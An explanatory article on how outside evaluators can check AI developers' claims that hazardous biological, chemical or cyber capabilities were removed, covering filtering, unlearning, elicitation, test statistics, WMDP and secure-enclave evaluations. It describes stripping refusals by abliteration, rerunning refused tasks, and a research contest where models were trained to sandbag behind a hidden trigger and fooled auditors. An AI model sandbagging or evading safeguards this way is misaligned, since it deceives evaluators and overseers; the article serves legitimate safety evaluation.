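# How outsiders can check a developer's claim that hazardous capabilities were removed from an AI model

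## What a removal claim says, and what would make it true

A removal claim is a developer's statement that an AI model lacks a hazardous capability because of something the developer did to its data, training or weights. Most of these claims concern capabilities that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. Developers usually make them in a system card or model card, the document a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models), private auditors and regulators may want to check the claim, but they seldom have access to the training data.

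In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which store any skill the model has of its own. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on narrower material to make it reason at length, use tools and behave as an assistant. The developer then either keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access, or publishes them for anyone to download. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model.

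### Three routes to removal

Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training data before the model learns from it. Typically an automated filter scores each document for how likely it is to contain, say, methods for making a virus more dangerous, and the developer drops every document above a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more hazardous pages but also removes more ordinary biology. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a survey of safeguards, lists filtering errors and damage to dataset quality among the difficulties of filtering at web scale. It also describes the link between the contents of the training data and the model's harmful capabilities as an open problem. For instance, a model might piece together a hazardous procedure from harmless related material.

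Unlearning starts from a model that already exists and changes it so that it loses particular knowledge or skills. The developer assembles a "forget set" of hazardous texts and a "retain set" of material worth keeping, and trains the model further on both. In the simplest version, this training minimises

L_retain(θ) − λ · L_forget(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, each L measures how badly the model predicts the texts in that set, and λ fixes how heavily forgetting counts. The model gets worse on the hazardous texts while the other term holds its performance steady elsewhere. The difficulty is that a small change to the weights can be enough to spoil the model's answers and still leave most of the underlying knowledge in place. Of the fine-tuning techniques that developers use to suppress harmful capabilities, the UK AI Security Institute writes that a few dozen training examples can undo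 them within minutes.

The last route is to leave out the relevant training. A model gains much of its skill at long technical tasks in post-training, where it attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A developer can exclude one kind of problem from this training. SecurityWeek reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had avoided training its Claude Opus 5 model directly on offensive cyber tasks.

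Leaving out training on a skill doesn't remove anything from a model, though, and skills carry over from one field to another. In Anthropic's own tests, as Quartz (2026) reported them, Opus 5 found software vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, the company's most capable system. But it turned its findings into working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Opus 5 was also better at cyber tasks than its predecessor, although Anthropic had held back cyber training from both. The missing training may explain some of the gap in exploits between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, but the two models differ in other ways too, and *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, attributes only part of the gap to it. In the system card for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that any cyber skill "likely emerges from its general capabilities,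 rather than targeted training". If that is right, a capability that a developer left out of training will tend to come back as its models improve at everything else.

### Refusal and blocking

Two other common safeguards, refusal training and output blocking, look much like removal from outside but leave the capability in the model. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Output blocking uses a separate program to stop requests or answers that it classifies as dangerous.

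A model's refusals can be easy to remove. In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, released the results of a test in which it put hundreds of requests that someone plotting an attack might make to more than 130 models. It scored each model out of 100 on how consistently it refused, giving more weight to graver subjects. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 97. The score fell to about 3 after "abliteration", a procedure that finds and removes the pattern in the weights by which the model recognises a harmful request. Abliteration is free and takes minutes on a small model.

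Abliteration teaches a model nothing new, so the original Llama could have produced anything the abliterated version could. In that sense, the ability had only been hidden. The fall from 97 to 3 does not show how good the ability was. Tech Against Terrorism says its score measures only whether a model complies with a request, not whether anyone could use the answer. The score could therefore mislead in both directions as a test of removal. A model with thoroughly filtered training data and no refusal training might score near zero because it answers every question, even if all its answers are wrong, while a model with full knowledge of the subject might score 97 because it has been trained well to refuse.

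A developer's own wording can make output blocking sound almost like removal. Anthropic (2026) writes that the added safeguards in Claude Fable 5 "block its ability to perform tasks" in fields where misuse could do great harm, including biology and cybersecurity. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model, and only Fable 5 has these added safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 shows how safeguards can conceal a capability. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of the cyber evaluations, but with safeguards the two performed comparably. An outside tester with access only to the safeguarded versions would have seen no increase.

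If a developer can make exceptions for vetted customers, that is a sign it has blocked a capability and not removed it. The developer could not give those customers access to an ability the model does not have. For example, Anthropic by default blocks requests to Opus 4.7 for help developing exploits, but security professionals can apply to have the block lifted.

### Four statements in one

Suppose a developer says: "We filtered out the dangerous biology, so our model cannot help with it." That sentence bundles together four statements:

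- The developer carried out the procedure it describes.
- The procedure removed the capability.
- The released model is the one that went through the procedure.
- The result still holds today.

Any of these can be false while the other three are true, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

To show that the procedure took place, an evaluator needs records: the filter itself, the documents it dropped, the forget set, or the list of tasks used in post-training. Testing the model cannot show this, since a model may be bad at virology because the developer filtered its data or because it is small.

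The records do little to show whether the procedure removed the capability from the finished model. To find out, the evaluator has to try hard to bring the capability out, which is called elicitation. Ideally, the evaluator also compares the result with that of a version that never went through the procedure, because a low score alone cannot show that the procedure caused it. The evaluator must also decide what counts as the model, such as whether to include its tools. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to use a browsing tool that searches the web and opens pages, so a model may still read a document during use that a filter kept out of its training.

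A removal claim has to be true of the released model in particular, because developers save many versions of a model during training. Anthropic's cards describe "snapshots" from different points in training, as well as a "helpful only" version without safeguards. For the biological tests of Opus 4.7, outside experts worked with a helpful-only version from an earlier snapshot, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026), a Chinese translation of the card. This is reasonable, since expert testing takes a long time and refusals would interfere with it. But customers use a different file from the one the experts examined, so the developer has to show that the experts' findings also apply to the released model.

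Finally, a result can become outdated even if nobody changes the weights. Anthropic first reported a score of 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real open-source software. It later raised the figure to 0.74 because it had adjusted the test set-up to draw out more of the same model's ability. A regulator who had accepted 0.67 as the ceiling would have been wrong from the start, but the decision would have looked sound for months.

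### The ladder of access

How much of this an outsider can check depends on what the developer shares. The UK AI Security Institute mainly distinguishes between testing inputs and outputs, which does not let auditors assess what happens when someone modifies the model, and full access, which allows more rigorous worst-case estimates. There are other levels of access between and beyond these two.

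| What the evaluator has | What this makes possible | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box access) | Asking questions, setting tasks, trying different prompts and tools | Reliably telling a missing capability from a refused or blocked one |
| Permission to fine-tune | Submitting training examples to the developer's service and testing the altered model | The weights themselves, and any training the service does not allow |
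| Weights | Stripping out refusals, training further without limits, examining the model's internals | What the model could do before the removal |
| Weights plus pre-removal checkpoint | Measuring how large a drop the procedure caused | Whether the training data was as the developer describes it |
| Data and filter | Seeing what the filter caught and what it missed | Whether this data really produced the released model |

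The steps are ordered by how much a developer shares, and a higher step does not replace the lower ones. Someone who has read the whole dataset but never run the model has learned very little about what the model can do.

The upper steps also differ by route. With unlearning, the developer only needs to have kept a pre-removal checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from before the change). Filtering happens before the model exists, so there is no earlier version to save. The nearest equivalent is an unfiltered twin, a second model trained in the same way on the same data without the filter. For a large model, that means paying for a second training run, and OpenAI puts the training run of gpt-oss-120b at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Where a developer left training out, there is no removed material to inspect, so an evaluator can only search the record of the training that did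 take place for cyber tasks under other names.

An open-weight release puts everyone on the middle step at once. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so any reasonably equipped laboratory can run and retrain it. But OpenAI's removal claim rests on the filter, which outsiders don't get when the weights are published.

### What two real claims disclose

OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the filtering in one sentence. OpenAI writes that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, "by reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and GPT-4o is an earlier OpenAI model. An outsider learns from this that a filter existed, roughly what it was for and where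 it came from, but not how OpenAI defined hazardous material, how many documents it removed or how often the filter made errors. A filter that worked well on one collection of text may also work less well on another, and OpenAI describes the gpt-oss data as weighted towards science, technology and coding.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b stayed below its threshold for "High" biological and chemical capability even after the company's own staff had fine-tuned it to do harm. This is useful evidence about the model, but OpenAI does not attribute the result to the filter, and could not do so without an unfiltered version to compare. On most of the biology evaluations, OpenAI found another open-weight model scoring at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, which suggests that gpt-oss-120b was among the stronger open models on those tests. The comparison can't show whether it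 would have scored higher without the filter.

Like OpenAI, other developers disclose little about their filtering. The UK AI Security Institute says Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported investigating such filters, but that the details of their methods, how they evaluate them and how effective they are "are not publicly known". Researchers, including the Institute's own, have published experiments showing that filtering can work, but an auditor cannot use those experiments to judge how well a particular company applied it to a particular product. In some cards it is unclear whether the developer is claiming removal at all. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", and a reader cannot tell from that phrase whether any of them targeted hazardous material.

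The claim about Claude Opus 4.7 is worded more weakly than its reputation suggests. When Anthropic released the model in April 2026, it wrote that the model's cyber capabilities were not as advanced as those of Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model on restricted release, and added in brackets: "indeed, during its training we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". "Differentially" here means reducing cyber skill while leaving other skills alone. Anthropic reported an attempt but did not say that it succeeded or name the method, which could have been any of the three routes or a mixture. In the headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, this became "deliberately scaling back cyber capabilities", which sounds as if the attempt succeeded.

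In the system card's cyber chapter, Anthropic repeats that it tried to reduce these capabilities differentially, again without naming a method or giving the size of any reduction. Its overall finding there is that Opus 4.7 was about as capable as Opus 4.6, a little better on some tests and a little worse on others, and it says it expected this given those efforts. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi gives the English wording as "roughly similar".

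The individual scores are mixed. On CyberGym, Opus 4.7 scored 0.73, against 0.74 for Opus 4.6 and 0.83 for Mythos Preview. On tasks that involved exploiting flaws in Firefox 147, it gained partial control in 45.2% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for Opus 4.6, but it almost never achieved a complete exploit. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.7 in an attack on a simulated company network and found that it completed fewer steps than Opus 4.6. The Institute called its results a lower bound and said that a larger budget or more attempts might have taken the model further.

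Anthropic's reduction effort may have worked even though the cyber scores stayed roughly flat. Opus 4.7 was much better than its predecessor at general programming. The Decoder reports that its score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, was 64.3%, up from 53.4%. If cyber skill normally rises with programming skill, the effort may have cancelled out a gain that would otherwise have come. But it is just as possible that the effort did almost nothing and the cyber tests were slow to reflect the improvement in programming. The doubling on the Firefox tasks is also hard to reconcile with an even reduction across cyber skills. Deciding between the two explanations would require a score for the model as it would have been without the effort, and neither the announcement nor the cyber chapter contains one. An outsider with access only to the model's outputs could repeat all of these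 tests and still not learn how much Anthropic had removed.

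## Testing the finished model from outside

The easiest way to check a removal claim is to give the finished model tasks that need the hazardous capability and count how many it completes. If the model writes a working exploit, the claim that it cannot write exploits is false, and the evaluator can establish this without seeing the training data. If the model fails, the evaluator learns only that it failed those tasks in that set-up.

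A low score on a test for hazardous capabilities can have four causes. The model may lack the ability, as the developer claims. It may refuse the task, or a separate program may block its answers. The evaluator may have failed to bring out the ability because of a clumsy prompt, missing tools or too small a budget. Or the model may be sandbagging, which means performing worse than it can. Evaluators have no direct test for a missing ability, so they have to rule out the other explanations.

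### Refusals and weak elicitation

Evaluators deal with refusals by testing a version of the model that does not refuse, with output blocking switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running models without their cyber safeguards as standard for this kind of evaluation. The US standards agency NIST reports that American and British government testers did the same with closed US models when comparing them with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

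An outsider cannot make such a version of a closed model. The developer has to supply it, and the evaluator has to trust that it has the same abilities as the product. With an open-weight model, the evaluator needs nobody's permission, and sometimes rerunning a refused task is enough. During the tests for the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The testers got past the refusals by rerunning those tasks a few times.

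Weak elicitation is harder to rule out, because an evaluator can always try a little more. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) for each attempt at a simulated network attack. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model's performance was still rising when it reached that limit, so its score was a minimum estimate of its ability. Small changes to the test setup can also raise scores. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Claude Opus 5 averaged 9.62 of the 16 stages on the way to a complete attack. It averaged 10.14 when an automatic message told it to keep trying whenever it gave up early.

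The result also depends on how the evaluator counts successes. In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular counts the tasks that the model solved at least once. An average over many attempts is a better measure of reliability, but a removal claim is about whether the model can do a task at all, and one success shows that it can.

A model can fail one test completely and still have considerable skill at cyberattacks, so outsiders who see only that result could misjudge it. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve it in any attempt. But Irregular found that Sol could complete 7 of 11 long attack scenarios and could find and exploit serious,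 previously unknown flaws in real systems.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services more easily than AISI intended, but bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human steering the model could have improved the results. AISI describes the results as showing the models' minimum capabilities.

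### Sandbagging

A model can underperform in a test without planning to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) names one possible cause, shallow unlearning, which hides an ability without removing it. Another possible cause is the training used to produce the non-refusing versions that evaluators rely on. If the developer trains only against explicit refusals, the model may accept every task but do some of them badly.

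Taylor and colleagues, who work at AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up a contest to test whether evaluators could catch sandbagging. One team prepared five models. It trained two of them to imitate a much smaller model unless a hidden trigger appeared in the input, one on a wide range of tasks and the other only on hacking challenges. The trigger let the team prove that the full ability was still there. The other three models were honest, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages halfway through their reasoning, to attract suspicion. A second team then had 160 working hours to decide which models were sandbagging, without knowing how the first team had made them.

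The second team judged one model in five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and said it was confident that only one model was fit for release, but that model was sandbagging. Reading transcripts did not help, because the sandbagger made the same mistakes a weaker model would make. New prompts did not help either, because they improved some honest models more than they improved the sandbagger. The team also had access to the weights and tried probes, small classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. These identified the sandbagger, but they also fired on an honest model's habit of using double negatives, and the team did not rely on them much.

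One of the team's errors is important for removal claims. They put the probability that one model was sandbagging at 95% because it performed worse than they expected for its size. The model was not sandbagging. It was Llama 3.1 8B, padded with layers that do nothing so that it looked larger. An auditor faces much the same problem with a model trained on properly filtered data, because it will be weaker in one field than its size suggests, as would a model hiding its ability in that field.

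In a second round, the evaluators could train the models. Training repeatedly on a single correct solution to a test task fully restored the performance of the model that had sandbagged broadly. The same training would have raised the other sandbagger's score on hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try it. The team's tally rose only to two models in five, partly because this training can also improve honest models, one of which gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions.

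Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. They recommend that developers train a model on correct examples of a task before measuring how well it does. An outside evaluator who wants to do this needs permission to fine-tune. The evaluator also needs a correct worked answer, which for a question about weapons is dangerous to write down. (Recovery tests, in which an evaluator keeps training to see how much effort brings a removed capability back, take the same idea much further.)

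The contest does not show how often evaluators would be fooled in practice, because it involved only one team of evaluators and a few models. A model with an artificial trigger may also be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for some other reason. The first team also trained its models to deceive, which a developer whose unlearning had merely failed would not do. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably could not sandbag undetectably without such training, though they give no strong assurance of this. But a developer that wanted a false removal claim to pass would have a reason to train its model this way.

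Under the contest's rules, the first team could not let its honest models fall more than five percentage points below the originals on any test. Taylor and colleagues say they needed this rule because they had no reliable way to verify that a model had genuinely lost an ability.

### How much a run of failures rules out

Suppose that the evaluator has dealt with refusals, has elicited well, and has still seen the model fail every time. If the model's true success rate is p, and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

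(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failures | Success rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 30 | up to 9.5% |
| 100 | up to 3% |
| 300 | up to 1% |

For larger numbers of attempts, 3 divided by n gives nearly the same answer.

AISI gives each model ten attempts at "The Last Ones", its simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network. A model that failed all ten could still have a success rate of about one in four. An attacker who made ten attempts with such a model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators should therefore base the number of attempts on how many an attacker could afford. At the prices in AISI's comparison, a full-length attempt cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 300 attempts would cost about $25,500 with Opus 4.6 and about $360 with DeepSeek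 V4-Pro. Unlike in AISI's simulation, a real company might notice the first few attempts and shut the attacker out, but the attacker could then move on to other companies.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they are not. On ExploitBench, Anthropic ran each model at least five times on each of 41 flaws, or at least 205 attempts per model. Claude Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits, so the formula puts its success rate below about 1.5%. But a model that fails on a flaw once will probably fail on it again for the same reason. If all the attempts on one flaw count as a single attempt, n is only 41 and the bound rises to 7%. Sonnet 5 also got through about 4 of the 16 stages on average, which an evaluator who scored only complete exploits would have missed.

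A failed attempt doesn't show that a model lacks a skill if the attempt ended before the skill was needed. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. The Decoder reports that it got stuck in the ordinary computer network and never reached the industrial equipment, so the test gave no evidence about whether it could carry out the industrial steps. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the version AISI tested first. The bound applies only to the version, tasks and set-up tested, however many failures the evaluator collects.

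### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic ranked Claude Opus 5, which it had not deliberately trained on cyber tasks, above Opus 4.8 and below Mythos 5 in cyber skill. It tested the models with safeguards off, so the blocking software cannot explain the differences.

| Anthropic's test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Firefox 147: attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
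| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: average solve rate on nine attack scenarios | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In the Firefox test, the model receives a set of known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine and has to turn one of them into an attack that copies a secret. Opus 5 made some progress almost as often as Mythos 5 but completed the attack much less often. On ExploitBench, it scored closer to Mythos 5, though still clearly lower.

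Anthropic also looked for sandbagging. An automated grader read 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities and scored 18 of them above the lowest level of concern. In 16 of these, the model had found a way to gain points by gaming the test but decided against it. Anthropic saw no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results. It describes the audit as lightweight, and 500 of the transcripts came from a non-refusing snapshot rather than the released model. The audit also relied on reading transcripts, which failed in the contest that Taylor and colleagues ran. Transcript reading would have a better chance against cruder sandbagging. In a practice round, where the first team made only a token effort to hide the sandbagging, it caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised no false alarm.

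In the system card, Anthropic reprints AISI's conclusion that Opus 5 "performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview". AISI tested early snapshots of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Opus 5 completed one of them, The Last Ones, in 8 of 10 attempts. "Doing Life" is a similar network with some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had solved it, and Opus 5 did not either, but it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than the best attempts by Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

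Anthropic's ranking and AISI's verdict can both be right, because the tests require different skills. To write an exploit for a modern browser engine, a model has to turn a small memory error into full control of the program. AISI's networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and the attacker has to find these weaknesses and link them over many steps. This probably depends more on general skill at long tasks, where Opus 5 is strong. But that can't be the whole explanation, because CyScenarioBench also consists of long, multi-stage attacks, and Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 there.

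The number of attempts matters too. A result of 8 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%. On Firefox, Opus 5 succeeded in 52% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88%, both within that range. Ten attempts per model would often miss a gap that 250 attempts show clearly.

AISI also found some of the gap that Anthropic reported. On Doing Life, Opus 5 had the best single attempt but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. On Cooling Tower, Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview. Averages are better than best attempts for ranking models, though a best attempt is good evidence of what a model can do.

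Finally, AISI tested an earlier version than the one Anthropic released. The released version may be stronger or weaker on these networks. The two versions of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 and then 6 of 10 attempts, which suggests the difference could be considerable, though part of that change may be chance with so few attempts.

Anthropic omitted cyber training from Opus 5 but did not claim to have removed any capability, and the model developed cyber skills anyway. AISI judged that it could attack small company networks with weak security once it had access to them. Anthropic gave the model nearly the same cyber safeguards as Claude Fable 5 rather than relying on the omission.

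AISI could therefore show, without seeing any training data, that the model could carry out a cyber attack even though Anthropic said it had not been trained on cyber tasks. But the tests could not confirm that Anthropic had left those tasks out, because a model trained on a few hundred of them might have produced the same scores.

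## Keeping the tests secret from the public and from the developer

A test of a model's knowledge of weapons can itself contain hazardous information. A question about the hardest step in making a virus more dangerous, for example, has to describe that step, and the answer key has to explain how to get past it. Such a test is an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread, so the evaluator has to keep it from the public.

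The evaluator also has to keep the test secret from the developer. The usual worry is that a leak raises scores, and *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the problem to a student seeing the exam questions in advance. But a developer making a removal claim wants a low score. If it has the questions, it can train the model to get them wrong and leave the surrounding knowledge alone. The evaluator would then learn nothing from the low score about questions that were not in the test.

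Test questions can also end up in a model's training by accident. When an evaluator tests a closed model through the developer's ordinary service, the questions arrive on the developer's computers as readable text. An employee looking for examples of dangerous requests might later add them to a forget set. Evaluators usually rely on contracts and on promises not to store the questions, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither rules out an accidental leak. The paper cites research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test data.

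### A public test built from proxies

In March 2024, a group led by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, published a test that it considered safe to release. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, because the questions cover knowledge close to the hazard and not the hazard itself.

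The experts first listed the steps an attacker would have to take, then wrote three kinds of questions. Some cover a precursor to the dangerous knowledge, such as published research on making existing pathogens more transmissible, which someone would need to understand before developing a new virus. Others cover a neighbouring topic, such as chemistry just short of the sensitive part. The rest cover a component of the dangerous knowledge, such as one of the several parts of a cyberweapon.

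At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether the question gave away anything sensitive, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against US export controls. The group withheld 122 biology questions from publication as too sensitive. The experts' time cost $200,000. Anjali Gopal, a biosecurity researcher on the project, told TIME that part of the difficulty was that a carelessly written set could direct people to the biggest threats.

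Li and colleagues also used the questions to test their own unlearning method. It reduced the biology score of Yi-34B, an open-weight model, from 76% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, its score fell only from 73% to 69%.

### Why a low score on proxies can mislead

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, while a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous. A removal claim depends on the first inference, which is reasonable for an ordinary model. Such a model learns hazardous facts and the related facts that WMDP tests from the same kind of literature, so it tends to acquire both or neither. Unlearning can break this link, because a developer may remove the related facts, which lowers the score, and leave the hazardous ones in place.

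The group checked for this with the 122 questions it had withheld. Its two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is good evidence that the method did more than suppress the published answers. But both sets of questions came from the same writing process, so the withheld set is a better test of whether the effect extends to more sensitive knowledge than of whether it extends to subjects the experts didn't think to cover.

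The method was also partly circular. To build the forget set for biology, Li and colleagues collected the scientific papers that the experts had used to write the WMDP biology questions. They did not train on the questions themselves, and they wanted a method that would generalise from limited samples. Still, they tested the model on questions based on the same papers they had used for unlearning. Both the unlearning and the test could have missed a dangerous technique that appeared only in other papers. For cybersecurity, they collected material from the code-hosting site GitHub and kept the passages most relevant to the test's topics.

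A model may also be able to answer some multiple-choice questions without the knowledge they are meant to test. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, gave three models the four answer options for each of the 1,273 questions in its version of the WMDP biology test, without the questions themselves. All three models picked the right answer for 405 questions (32%). Some of these answers may reflect real knowledge, since a model might recognise which option is a true statement. But if all 405 can be solved from patterns in the wording, a model with no hazardous knowledge could answer them, guess at the other 868, and score about 49%.

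Yi-34B's score of 31% after unlearning therefore looks oddly low, since a model that had never studied the subject should do better by spotting the patterns. Unlearning may have disrupted the way the model handles the subject rather than merely leaving it ignorant. When Li and colleagues attacked the unlearned model with automatically generated prompts, it produced gibberish. Such disruption might be easier to reverse than ignorance, though a question set cannot show whether it is.

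Developers still use WMDP, although it has been public since 2024. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a run of all 408 chemistry questions and cautions that a higher score would not by itself show that a model could help with chemical weapons. Others have used the biology questions as a target for unlearning, according to *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a different biological test. A low WMDP score is therefore weak evidence of removal unless the developer can show that it did not use the questions or their sources to choose what to remove.

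Evaluators who want a more realistic test have to keep it private. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) proposes that a weapons benchmark should measure whether a model can design a new toxic molecule or a workable way to make one, rather than whether it can describe a nerve agent. The answer key to such a test would be far more dangerous than anything in WMDP. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests models on biological tasks that they carry out with software tools, lists keeping information hazards to a minimum among its principles.

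### Private tests and the developer's weights

Several organisations now hold private test sets. The UK AI Security Institute has confidential datasets but has published little about them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has a set of prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, keeps a reserve for its AILuminate benchmark, made up of prompts that no model had ever processed. These prompts cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and subjects such as hate speech and self-harm.

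AILuminate measures whether a model's responses break a set of rules about harmful content. Like Tech Against Terrorism's test, it is closer to a test of refusals than of knowledge, so a good result would not support a claim that hazardous capabilities were removed.

An evaluator with a private test set can send it to the developer's service and risk a leak, or ask the developer for the weights and run the test privately. Developers rarely hand over weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that governments and companies increasingly treat weight security as a national security matter. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

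### A test in which neither side shows its secret

One solution is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that runs agreed code on secret inputs and can prove which code it ran. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign messages that anyone can check against the manufacturer's published certificates. While the enclave is running, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so the company that owns the computer cannot read it.

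Trask and colleagues describe a test for which the developer brings the weights and the evaluator brings the questions:

1. One side rents a computer with an enclave from a cloud company. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
2. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of all the software it is running, and compares this with the fingerprint it expected. If they differ, that side sends nothing.
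3. If the two sides' programs need to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions to write their code against.
4. Each side uploads its code and its secret files through an encrypted connection. It may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets, but an automatic check confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
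5. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved it.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to whichever side the two have agreed on, and shuts down.

The fingerprint in step 2 is useful only if the evaluator knows which software it identifies. Ideally, the software is open source and anyone who rebuilds it gets the same fingerprint. Otherwise, the evaluator can tell that the software has not changed, but not what it does.

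This arrangement also gives the evaluator a good answer to the question of which model took the test. The enclave can sign a fingerprint of the weights, and customers can later check it against the released model. (Researchers have also proposed enclaves as a way to prove how a developer trained a model, which is a harder problem.)

### What the pilots have run

| Pilot | Model | Questions | Reported time or cost |
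|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2, a small public model | 5 rows from a public biology dataset | 28 minutes, of which 71 seconds went on transfer and computing |
| University of Cambridge, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor |
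| Google DeepMind with AVERI, MLCommons and Singapore's institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Private prompts from MLCommons and from Singapore's institute | Not published |

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working with data that its owners cannot share, supplied the software for the 2024 and 2026 pilots. In 2024, neither side had a real secret to protect. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models and the five rows for the institute's confidential data. It took the participants nearly all of the 28 minutes to agree on what to run, although everyone was on the same call.

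If every change of prompt, tool or budget needs a new round of approval, evaluators may settle for less thorough elicitation, which matters when they are checking a removal claim. They could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on code that tries many approaches automatically. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that enclaves still need all the parties online at the same time, and that such tools probably have to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

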